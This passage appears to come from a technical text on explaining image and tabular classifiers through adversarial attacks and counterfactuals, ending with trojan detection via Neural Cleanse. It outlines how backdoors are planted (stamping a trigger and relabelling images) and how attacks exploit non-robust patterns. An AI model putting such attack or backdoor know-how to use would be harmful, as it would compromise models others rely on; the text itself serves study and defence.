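Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the two kinds of search differ in practice. Their theory covers models that are linear near the input, with score f(x) = w·x + b and the decision boundary at zero. They put the weight λ on the distance instead of the score and use squared ℓ2 distance. The two perturbations are then:

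counterfactual: δ = −f(x) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool: δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

DeepFool and the counterfactual search move the input in the same direction, but the counterfactual search stops slightly earlier. If the score is −3 and w has length 2, DeepFool moves the input by 1.5. The counterfactual search moves it by 1.2 when λ is 1 and by 1.49 when λ is 0.04. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the two coincide at a specific nonzero value of λ, but their formula gives an exact match only as λ approaches zero.

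They also proved upper limits on how far the results of the counterfactual search can be from those of DeepFool and of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The limits are smaller for inputs near the decision boundary. They tested the limits on three datasets, which covered 48,842 people in a census sample, 10,000 defendants and 1,000 credit applicants. Every pair of results fell within the limits, although the limits for neural networks relied on a linear approximation.

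The more informative test compared how the perturbations ranked the features. A rank correlation of 1 means that two perturbations put the features in the same order. The comparison included two methods that search through the codes of a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic inputs. One of them, C-CHVAE, produces counterfactuals, and the other, NAE, produces adversarial examples. These are the average correlations for neural networks:

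| Attack | Gradient counterfactual, defendants | Gradient counterfactual, census | C-CHVAE, defendants | C-CHVAE, census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

How a method searches is a better predictor of its result than whether it is meant to explain or to attack. A gradient-based explanation resembles a gradient-based attack more than an explanation from a generative model does.

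The experiment removes some of the differences that are supposed to matter. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm throughout instead of the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend, and they let every feature change, including those an applicant can't alter. The data also had named columns, so the problem of unreadable features hardly arose. The results show that the algorithms are nearly interchangeable under these conditions, but they don't show that people would find the algorithms' outputs equally useful.

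Some researchers now use the similarity. Zhang and colleagues have a graph method that takes its candidate edges from an attack. They hypothesise that the edges an attack adds closely resemble the part of the graph that a counterfactual explanation would pick out.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people can't see

The pixels found may make no sense to a person because the search is flawed, or because the model really does rely on them. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that help to tell these cases apart. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real members of the target class, and faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about that class. A 7 covered in noise isn't a plausible 9, but it could be faithful to a model that recognises 9s partly by faint patterns.

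Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many models do work like this. They use "feature" to mean any quantity a model could compute from an input, such as how furry an animal looks. We will call these quantities "patterns" to distinguish them from the input features in S, such as single pixels. A pattern is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it stays correlated with that label after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards any useful pattern, even if it is not robust or people cannot see it.

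They tested this by training networks on images whose labels all looked wrong:

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They ran a small targeted attack until a standard network labelled the image "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They relabelled the altered image "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

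In one version, they chose the target classes at random. In the other, each class always had the same target, so every dog might become a "cat". The accuracy on ordinary test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets is the harder test because the visible patterns are misleading. If every picture with the shape of a dog has the label "cat", a network that learns from the shape will call real dogs cats. The network still reached 43.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. It must therefore have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures of cats.

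This is strong evidence that targeted attacks exploit patterns that really help predict the class. An unreadable heat map may therefore show evidence the network uses, and the adversarial artifacts that Hsieh and colleagues suspected in SHAP's rankings could be part of that evidence. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They warn that methods that make explanations look more sensible may do so by hiding patterns the model depends on.

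The experiment doesn't show that every perturbation contains evidence that holds for real images. Gabriel Goh found that, with random targets, traces of visible patterns also leaked into the altered images and accounted for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing that carried over to real images. Unreadable pixels can therefore be real evidence or an accident of one network, and a heat map doesn't show which.

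People can also see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which participants saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label at rates well above chance. But choosing from a list of labels is much easier than looking at an image and explaining why the model made a mistake.

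### Are the patterns real or only shortcuts?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that the patterns help a network that learns from labelled images, but doubt that this makes them real. A small mark added to every training image of a cat would also help a network to recognise cats, although the mark has nothing to do with cats. The researchers propose that a real pattern should be useful under very different kinds of training.

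Li and colleagues made two sets of images with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, which alters one image until a network's internal response to it matches the response to a second image. The altered images mainly contain robust patterns when the network is robust, and non-robust ones when it is a standard network. Li and colleagues then trained networks on these images in four ways: using the labels, comparing differently altered views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could name the classes from the network's internal activations, as a fraction of the result with ordinary images.

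On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for the robust patterns and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Under the original test, which used only labelled training, the two had been almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the lowest fractions were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

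Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts, which fits their results, but a shortcut can still be the true reason for a prediction. If a classifier recognises cats by a planted mark, a heat map that leaves out the mark is wrong. The results do limit what a reader can infer about the world from these patterns. The unreadable pixels between "7" and "9" may show how one type of training separates the classes without showing anything that distinguishes 7s from 9s in general.

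They also challenge Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks trained only on the robust patterns become robust. Against a stronger attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, such networks classified at most about 19 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Removing the unreadable patterns from the training data therefore leaves most of the vulnerability, so some of it probably comes from how networks process data.

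### Interference between patterns

A recent explanation of this kind is based on superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than its internal activations have dimensions. Each pattern is a direction in the space of those activations, and with more directions than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores for ImageNet from 512 numbers.

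When the network reads off how strongly one pattern is present, it also picks up some of the others:

reading for pattern j = activation of j + the sum, over the other patterns i, of (activation of i) · (overlap of i with j)

The second part is interference. Suppose a network detects the loop of a 9 along one direction, and 100 unrelated patterns each overlap with it by 0.1. An ordinary image might activate three of them at strength 1, which adds 0.3 to the loop reading. An attack could activate all 100 at strength 0.05, which adds 0.5, even though none of the patterns is noticeable and the image contains no loop. Ordinary images rarely do this, because each one activates only a few patterns.

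Superposition, in which a network represents unrelated patterns in overlapping ways, would explain why the altered pixels look arbitrary. The attack would pick them because each slightly activates many unrelated patterns, and the overlaps add up to move the classifier toward the chosen class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) goes further and argues that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples.

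The evidence that overlapping patterns make a network vulnerable to attack is strongest in small artificial networks, where researchers know the patterns in advance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of how many patterns share each dimension. According to the survey, the evidence for deep networks consists of correlations between the direction of attacks and interference in the last layer. Nobody has traced an attack through the individual patterns in a deep network and shown that their overlaps caused the error.

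What an attack explains about the original prediction depends on whether it uses non-robust patterns or interference. If it exploits patterns that real 9s contain, their absence from the 7 is part of the reason the model didn't predict "9". If it works through interference, the altered pixels show how a 9 can be faked but explain little about the original 7, where interference was weak. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. The relabelling experiment is hard to explain by interference alone, because the second network learned something that worked on real images.

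### Inputs unlike any training example

Attacks can also reach t through inputs that the training data never covered. In MNIST, the corner pixels are almost always black. Suppose a network's margin between "7" and "9" is:

margin = 3 − v − 10u

Here v is the amount of white in the gap at the upper left and u is the brightness of a corner pixel. Since u is zero in every training image, the weight of 10 on u never affects the network's accuracy, and training does not correct it. An attack limited to the corner pixel needs a change of only 0.3, while one limited to the gap needs 3. Restricted robustness would therefore rank the corner pixel far ahead of the gap, although that pixel has never helped the network tell a 7 from a 9.

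Tanay and Griffin, whose account Freiesleben draws on, hold that adversarial examples lie just outside the real data, near a decision boundary that is tilted toward that data. Freiesleben adds a reason why images are especially prone to this. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and images from different classes are far apart, so the nearest input with another prediction is likely to be one that the network has never had to classify. This is much less likely for a table with a few columns.

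In the experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the network's boundary was very far away along uninformative directions. Their training data contained random noise in those directions, so a network that relied on them would have made errors during training. This is consistent with the example because the corner pixel never varies, so a network can rely on it without making such errors.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to real data from the new class without leaving the region where the model predicts that class. Suppose a bank's model approves every income above $45,000 but also, by accident, incomes between $31,000 and $31,200, a range in which it had no training examples. An applicant with an income of $30,000 would learn that $31,000 would have been enough. This nearest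 counterfactual is easy to understand but unjustified, because no approved applicant in the training data has an income in that range.

Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of unjustified counterfactual explanations on several datasets, and most of the methods they examined didn't distinguish these from justified ones. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes the problem to classifiers that overfit their training data or generalise too far beyond it. A method that can only query the model cannot detect either fault.

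Staying close to real data doesn't fully solve this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that adversarial regions also exist among the realistic inputs a generative model can produce. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a method can find plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. A plausible explanation is therefore not evidence that the model behaves sensibly on nearby inputs.

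The main reply to the objection is that strange inputs still show how the model behaves. The bank's model would approve an applicant with an income of $31,000, and the network would classify a 7 with a gray corner as a 9. An engineer needs to know about both behaviours, since an attacker could exploit them and an unusual input could trigger them by accident. Browne and Swift similarly argue that researchers must expect people to plant adversarial examples in the world on purpose.

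The reply works for some questions but not for others. Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the process it is meant to represent. "The model would have predicted 9 if this corner were gray" is a true explanation of the model, but it doesn't describe how 7s differ from 9s. It is also a poor answer to someone asking what led the model to its prediction in this case, because the corner was just as black in every 9 the network had received. An attack limited to recognisable changes would highlight the gap instead, but the network would still have a weight of 10 on the corner pixel.

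## Can the attack be made to change only things people recognise?

Researchers have tried to limit attacks to recognisable changes by constraining the search, training a different kind of classifier, and adding up perturbations from many images. Each approach can produce pictures that make sense to a person, but the pictures may show details the classifier ignores or leave out patterns it uses.

### Penalising changes inside the network

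A small disturbance can grow as it passes through a deep network. If each of 16 layers made it 1.5 times larger, it would end up more than 600 times its original size. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, suspect that adversarial perturbations exploit this growth, which would help explain why they can change a prediction without concentrating on the object in the photograph.

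Their attack therefore pays a price for changing the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. It minimises:

(margin − T)² + λ′ · (the sum over chosen layers of ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖₂²) + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here C_l(x) is the output of layer l, and the margin is the score for y minus the highest other score, both computed on the altered image x′. With T set to −2, the attack seeks an image for which another class scores 2 higher than y. That can be any other class, so the attack is untargeted. Replacing the highest other score with z_t would make the attack target t, but Elliott and colleagues didn't test that version. They turn the perturbation into a heat map by squaring the change at each pixel and blurring the result.

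Elliott and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. A program drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the true box around the object. The result counted as an error if the area the two boxes shared was less than half of the area they covered together. The error rate was 46 percent without the penalty on intermediate layers, 43 percent with it, and 41 percent when the map was also multiplied by the gradient of the class score. Integrated gradients had an error rate of 44 percent. The differences are small, and they had used the first 1,000 images to choose which layers to penalise, which may make their method look better than it is.

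The penalty helped more in a test of whether the most highlighted point lies on the object. It raised the success rate from 81.2 to 85.1 percent, although the best rival method reached 88.0 percent. Always choosing the center of the image gave 69.6 percent.

The changes remain invisible. Elliott and colleagues think this is because tiny changes to many pixels still add up, even when the network can't magnify them. A heat map that highlights a butterfly therefore shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not what would have to change about the butterfly.

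The method uses only the classifier's own layers, so no outside model can add detail to the explanation. But it is designed to avoid perturbations that exploit the network's instability, so the explanation leaves out part of how the network behaves. The localisation tests can't detect this omission, because any map that highlights the object scores well.

### Passing the attack through a diffusion model

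A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a realistic picture by removing a little at a time. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, place a diffusion model in front of the classifier to filter the attack. Their method, ACE, starts with the original image and repeats four steps:

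1. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the current image.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise, along with many faint patterns that an ordinary attack would use.
3. The classifier scores the cleaned image, and the program traces the gradient of the loss for t back through the classifier and the diffusion model to the pixels.
4. PGD changes the pixels to lower that loss, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original.

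The search minimises L(F(x′), t) + λ · d(x′, x), where F is the noising and denoising and d is the ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance. The first step follows a simple rule:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · random noise

If a is 0.99, the image keeps 99.5 percent of its strength and the noise has a typical size of 0.1. A faint pattern of size 0.01 disappears under that noise, but the outline of a mouth remains visible. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the filter as keeping the counterfactual on the data manifold, the region of image space where the training images lie.

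The filter also makes unnecessary changes. When the target is "smiling", for example, it may alter the person's hair. A second stage therefore marks the areas that changed most, redraws only those with the diffusion model, and restores the rest of the original photograph.

On small photographs of celebrities from the CelebA collection, ACE changed the classifier's prediction about smiling in 99.9 percent of cases and about age in 99.4 percent. ImageNet was harder. Jeanneret and colleagues tried to turn each class into the other for three pairs of similar animals:

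| Pair of classes | Success with the ℓ1 penalty | Success with the ℓ2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

They point out that the ImageNet classifier also uses an animal's surroundings, so they consider it unsound to choose a target class without knowing anything about the image.

Their realism scores depend on which photographs are used for comparison. The usual measure compares the altered photographs with the originals, which favours any method that leaves most pixels unchanged. On this measure, when the target was a different age group in larger portraits, ACE with the ℓ2 penalty scored 16.4 and DiME, their earlier method, scored 18.7 (lower is better). When they compared the altered portraits with different photographs, DiME did slightly better, with 27.8 against 28.2.

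### What the diffusion model adds and removes

When ACE succeeds, the edited picture changes the prediction, but some of the edits may have no effect on it. Suppose a classifier scores "not smiling" 3 points above "smiling" for some face. Showing the teeth lowers this margin by 4, and raising the cheeks doesn't affect it. A diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs may raise the cheeks anyway, because people who smile usually do. A reader who sees both changes could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the cheeks.

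The filter can also hide the real reason for a prediction. If the classifier recognised smiles partly by a faint texture, the diffusion model would tend to remove that texture before the image reached the classifier, and the attack would have to change something else to reach the target. Ilyas and colleagues warned about methods that make explanations look sensible in this way.

Jeanneret and colleagues checked two of their explanations with new photographs. Many of the generated pictures that changed "young" to "old" had added a frown, so they photographed a person before and after frowning. The frown changed the classifier's answer to "old". Other generated pictures suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It did classify a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. The photographs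 are much better evidence than the generated pictures because the diffusion model played no part in them, but there are only a handful and they cover only two findings.

### Borrowing the gradient of a second classifier

Other methods use the classifier to steer the diffusion model as it generates an image. They add noise to the photograph until only its rough structure remains. As the diffusion model removes the noise, the classifier's gradient for t pushes the picture toward the target class.

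An ordinary classifier's gradient is often too noisy to produce visible changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) therefore uses a robust model's gradient when it lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's. Otherwise, the method uses the direction within that limit that is closest to the robust model's gradient.

A limit of 30 degrees still gives the robust model a lot of influence. At the edge of the cone, a step of length 1 has a component of 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it. The perpendicular component comes entirely from the robust model.

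The difference is easy to see in medical images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attempt to turn photographs of healthy retinas into examples of diabetic eye disease. The ordinary classifier's gradient produced barely noticeable lesions, while a robust classifier, alone or combined with the ordinary one, produced more realistic changes. When turning diseased retinas into healthy ones, the diffusion model removed lesions even with only the ordinary classifier to guide it.

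Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whose features such pictures show. They generated explanations for several ImageNet classifiers, including one with random weights that had learned nothing. They then asked other classifiers whether the altered pictures belonged to the target class. The ranges below cover four or five of these judges:

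| Classifier under study | Judges that saw the target class, with the borrowed gradient | Same, without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| Random weights | 14–23% | 0–4% |

The untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, yet another classifier assigned up to 23 percent of its "explanations" to the target class. The target-class features in them must have come from the robust helper, because they almost disappeared without it. The same test suggests that much of the recognisable content in the explanations for AlexNet and ConvNeXt also came from the helper.

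Väth and colleagues propose discarding any picture that the classifier under study doesn't itself assign to the target class. This would remove every picture made for the untrained network, which never predicted the target. It wouldn't solve the problem for ConvNeXt, which assigned 95 percent of its pictures to the target class with the borrowed gradient and about 83 percent without it. Most of the pictures made with the borrowed gradient would pass the check even though they mix the features of two models.

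ACE doesn't need a robust helper, so this criticism doesn't apply to it directly. The diffusion model can still add details of its own.

### Leaving spurious attributes unchanged

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, from July 2025, adds another constraint to ACE's search because ACE sometimes changes attributes that merely accompany the target class. In one set of pictures, ACE put dark patches on women's chins to make them "old". The paper attributes this to the correlation between beards and age among men in the training data.

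The new method, CECAS, first trains a separate network to split the classifier's internal representation of an image into a causal part and a spurious part. An auxiliary classifier then learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. During the attack, a penalty keeps the auxiliary classifier's output close to what it was for the original photograph:

L(F(x′), t) + α · (change in the auxiliary classifier's output)

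A second attack, with an ℓ1 penalty, finds the areas that need to change, and the diffusion model restores the rest of the photograph.

CECAS changed the prediction about smiling in 97.9 percent of the larger celebrity portraits, compared with 77.5 percent for ACE. For age, the figures were 96.2 and 63.5 percent. But Jeanneret and colleagues reported success rates of at least 95 percent in their own face experiments with ACE, so the rerun may have used settings less favorable to it.

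The ImageNet comparison is also weak. On the two cat breeds, CECAS succeeded 83.3 percent of the time and ACE 80.0 percent. All the ImageNet success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each pair of classes may have had only 30 test images. In that case, the difference between the methods on cats would be a single image.

The most revealing experiment varied α, the strength of the penalty. As α increased, CECAS changed fewer predictions about smiling. If the classifier ignored the spurious attributes, penalising changes to them should barely reduce the attack's success, so the fall suggests that the classifier does respond to them. The paper draws the same conclusion and attributes many of the successes at low α to shortcuts.

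This makes CECAS's pictures less suitable for finding out how the classifier works. If a classifier does use chin shadows to judge a woman's age, the dark patches are an accurate and useful warning, but CECAS would tend to remove them. Such a penalty might also suppress high cheekbones, which Jeanneret and colleagues confirmed as a cue for smiling. The pictures are better suited to showing someone which meaningful change would alter the result.

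The network that divides the representation determines which attributes count as spurious. Its division relies on the assumption that the causal and spurious parts are independent, and may not match a person's idea of cause. In the paper, GPT-4o also rated the images for qualities such as realism. CECAS scored higher than ACE on seven of eight datasets, but those ratings don't measure whether the classifier uses the attributes that changed.

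### Why attacks on robust models draw recognisable features

Researchers can train the classifier to ignore changes that people can't see, instead of constraining the attack. The invented network with the margin 3 − v − 10u, where v is the white in the gap and u is the brightness of the corner pixel, illustrates this.

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images with their original labels. Because the corner has a weight of 10, brightening it by 0.5 reduces the margin from 3 to −2, and the network mislabels the 7. Training then lowers that weight. If it falls to 0.1, even a fully white corner lowers the margin by only 0.1. The attack then has to fill the gap, which also makes the figure look more like a 9 to a person.

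A robust network gains little by relying on a pattern that a small perturbation can erase or fake, so it has to rely on patterns that differ between the classes by more than the permitted perturbation. These are often large shapes and colors, and a targeted attack has to add them to the image to reach the chosen class. But robust training limits only the norm of the perturbation, so the network can still rely on a large pattern that means nothing to a person.

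Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Their attack limits the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation to concentrate the changes in fewer pixel values. The simplest attack of this kind changes one pixel value per step, which is too slow for photographs, so theirs changes a chosen fraction of the values at each step, picking those with the largest gradients. It takes less than a second per image.

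They used the attacks to explain the network's mistakes. It had classified a photograph of a sidewinder, a desert snake, as a horned viper. An attack that made the network more confident in "horned viper" enlarged the spikes above the snake's eyes, which suggests that those spikes caused the confusion. An attack toward "sidewinder" strengthened the blotches on its skin, but the changes were diffuse and harder to interpret. For a mosque that the network had misclassified, the attack toward "mosque" drew a minaret rising from the dome. (The caption attributes these pictures to an ordinary ℓ2 attack, although the text presents them as examples of the sparse method.)

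Starting from random noise, the sparse attack produced a fin and a black-and-white body for "white shark", while the ℓ2 attack appeared to add the bars of a diving cage. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis infer that ImageNet's shark photographs may often show a cage. The images are persuasive, but the paper includes only a few and does not report how often the attacks produce something recognisable.

These explanations describe the robust network. An ordinary ResNet-50 might also associate sharks with cages, but it could rely on faint patterns that adversarial training would have removed, and pictures from the robust network would not show those patterns. The same limit applies to the counterfactuals that ATOS produces from robust models.

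Using the robust network in place of the ordinary one would remove this mismatch, but robust networks are usually less accurate. The robust ResNet-50 that Väth and colleagues used was 57.9 percent accurate on ImageNet, compared with 63.3 percent for the much older AlexNet and 87.8 percent for the far larger ConvNeXt.

### Training a classifier on its own counterfactuals

Counterfactual Training, which Altmeyer and colleagues introduced in January 2026, aims more directly at good explanations. During training, the program repeatedly picks examples, chooses a random target class for each and searches for a counterfactual. It then uses the results in two ways.

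If the search reaches t, the program compares the finished counterfactual with a real example of t. Training raises the score for t on the real example and lowers it on the counterfactual, so that the network learns not to accept poor imitations. The program also keeps an unfinished counterfactual from an earlier step, when no feature had changed by more than ε. It treats this as an adversarial example and trains the network to keep the original label. The full objective is:

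ordinary loss + λ_div · [ z_t(counterfactual) − z_t(real example) ] + λ_adv · (loss for the original label on the unfinished counterfactual) + λ_reg · (sum of the squared scores)

The last term keeps the scores from growing without limit. As the counterfactuals become more like real members of t, the two scores in brackets get closer and their effects on the network balance out.

Users can also protect features that a person can't change, such as age. The program copies the counterfactual's value for that feature into the real example, so a difference in that feature has no effect on training. The network then has to distinguish the classes by the other features.

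Altmeyer and colleagues compared small networks trained in this way with ordinary ones on four artificial datasets, four tables of real data and MNIST. They measured implausibility as the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the target class.

| Data | Reduction in implausibility | Reduction in the change needed when some features are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 58.9% | 43.0% |
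| Census records | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44.2% |
| Credit card defaults | 10.1% | −18.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66.0% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −35.1% |
| Average of all nine | 15.6% | 18.5% |

Plausibility improved only modestly outside the artificial data. The paper's figure of up to 90 percent is for the concentric circles, on a second measure that compares whole distributions. On MNIST, counterfactuals scored as less plausible on this measure, but the uncertainty was too large to support any conclusion. The tests also generated counterfactuals with ECCCo, the search that had supplied the training examples, which probably favors the new networks.

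The gain in robustness is clearer. Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 0.1 per feature. The accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while networks with Counterfactual Training stayed much more accurate. Counterfactual Training left accuracy on unaltered data about the same, except on the Give Me Some Credit data, where accuracy fell substantially.

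Counterfactual Training also makes some counterfactuals harder to find. The share of searches that reached their target fell from 99 to 68 percent on the census data and from 100 to 72 percent on credit card defaults. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the training removes easy but implausible ways to reach the target, and that longer searches can find more counterfactuals. That is reasonable, but a refused applicant may need an explanation even when the search fails.

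Protecting a feature doesn't always make the network ignore it. When age was protected, the network's sensitivity to it fell to zero on the credit card default data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the Give Me Some Credit data. Other features can also act as proxies for the protected one.

The features in these explanations come from the newly trained network alone, since no generator adds details. An organisation that uses the new network can therefore use its counterfactuals to explain the network's decisions, but not those of an earlier network. Altmeyer and colleagues found that the method also works when they introduce it halfway through training, so an organisation could apply it to an existing network as a final stage of training. They haven't tested it on photographs, where unreadable perturbations cause the most trouble.

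### Adding up perturbations from many images

*Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the ordinary classifier and searches for a single perturbation that moves many different images to the same target class. Because the perturbation has to work on many images, the search should favor patterns that the network associates with the target in general.

They take 256 random ImageNet photographs, none from the target class t, and choose one as the seed. At each step, the program averages the gradients for a batch of photographs, giving the seed half of the total weight. It adds the resulting change to the perturbation and scales the perturbation down if its ℓ2 norm exceeds 10. The first phase ends when the average probability of t reaches 0.8.

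Averaging helps because the parts of the gradient that are specific to each photograph tend to cancel. If those parts were independent, averaging over 256 photographs would shrink them to one sixteenth of their usual size and leave the shared part unchanged.

The program then filters the perturbation. It feeds the perturbation itself into the classifier's convolutional layers and averages their outputs into a rough map of where they respond most. It multiplies the perturbation by 5 in those areas and sets it to zero everywhere else. The search then resumes, and the program filters the perturbation again every 50 steps until step 300.

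For VGG-16, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the perturbations came to contain shapes that people can associate with target classes such as "nail" or "centipede". Jalwana and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations therefore carry human-readable content in a primitive form, and that this drastically weakens the claim that ordinary networks represent images differently from people.

The filter is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because it amplifies some areas and erases others, making the patterns look more compact and object-like than the raw perturbation. It uses the classifier's own layers, so it doesn't import a shape from another model. But we can't tell from the filtered pictures alone how much of the recognisable content was there before filtering.

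The longer version of Akhtar and colleagues' work includes a better test. They ran their fooling attack on VGG-16 without the filter or a limit on the norm until it moved every unseen test image of the source class to the target class. Features resembling the target class still appeared, repeated across the perturbation, so the filter can't be their only source.

Without a norm limit, a large enough change could paint the target over the image. Akhtar and colleagues don't give the size of the perturbations in those pictures. In a related experiment on another network, MobileNet-V2, the average ℓ2 norms ranged from about 3,600 to 7,400. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a typical change of 9 to 19 brightness levels out of 255 per color value. Their ordinary attacks had a limit of 4,500, or about 12 levels, so some of the unlimited perturbations were no larger than the ones they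 describe as hard to see.

Recognisable patterns can therefore emerge from an ordinary network without the filter, but this doesn't show that ordinary adversarial perturbations consist of them. Averaging over many images is itself a kind of filter, since it removes whatever works on only one photograph, and nothing removes those parts from an attack on a single image. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that a network can use both visible shapes and faint patterns.

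The presentation also favours recognisable results. Jalwana and colleagues chose the probability threshold of 0.8 partly because it gave clear patterns, and they didn't ask independent viewers to name the objects. The perturbations in the longer paper are magnified tenfold for display. Akhtar and colleagues accept that robust models encode the overall structure and texture of images more clearly than ordinary models do, and they used robust models for their most realistic pictures.

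The accumulated patterns are probably the classifier's own features, because the search uses no generator, second classifier or photographs of the target class. But they describe the class in general, and an attack that explains a single photograph cannot use the averaging that made the patterns readable.

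## How can one check that the reported features are the ones the model uses?

The most direct check is to train a model to predict class t whenever a particular mark appears in the input, so that the tester knows a feature the model uses. The tester then runs the explanation method without giving it the mark and compares the features it reports with the mark.

Security researchers call such a planted association a trojan or backdoor, and they call the mark that activates it the trigger. A common way to plant a trojan is to stamp the trigger on some training images and change their labels to t. The trained model still classifies ordinary images correctly, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the trojan.

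### Looking for an unusually small patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for triggers with a targeted attack. An ordinary attack alters one image, but theirs looks for a single patch that sends every image to t. The patch has a pattern Δ, which holds the colors, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original image:

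patched image = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the program minimises:

(loss for t on the patched versions of a set of clean images) + λ · ‖m‖₁

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. Those pixels are the feature set S. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch still works on more than 99 percent of the clean images.

If the model has a trojan, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough to move any image to t. For a class without a trojan, the patch has to overcome the evidence in every kind of image and usually needs many more pixels. The program therefore repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. It finds the median size, then the median distance from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and calculates:

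anomaly index = |size of this mask − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. For example, if the median size is 70 and the MAD is 8, a class with a mask of size 16 has an index of 4.6, so the program flags it. A mask of size 55 gives an index of 1.3, which is too low to flag.

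Wang and colleagues tested this on six networks with trojans. They trained four themselves, using a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from researchers who had used a different method, which ties the trigger to selected neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2.

The program also flagged 23 innocent classes in a face network with 1,283 people, and one in a network with 2,622. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes that far below the median by chance, so the threshold of 2 is too lenient for models with many classes. (The clean version of the same network had no class below it, however, so chance may not be the whole story.)

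### Finding the trojan but not the trigger

The method detected every trojan, but it didn't always recover the trigger:

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | Overlap in the neurons they activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 23 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 |
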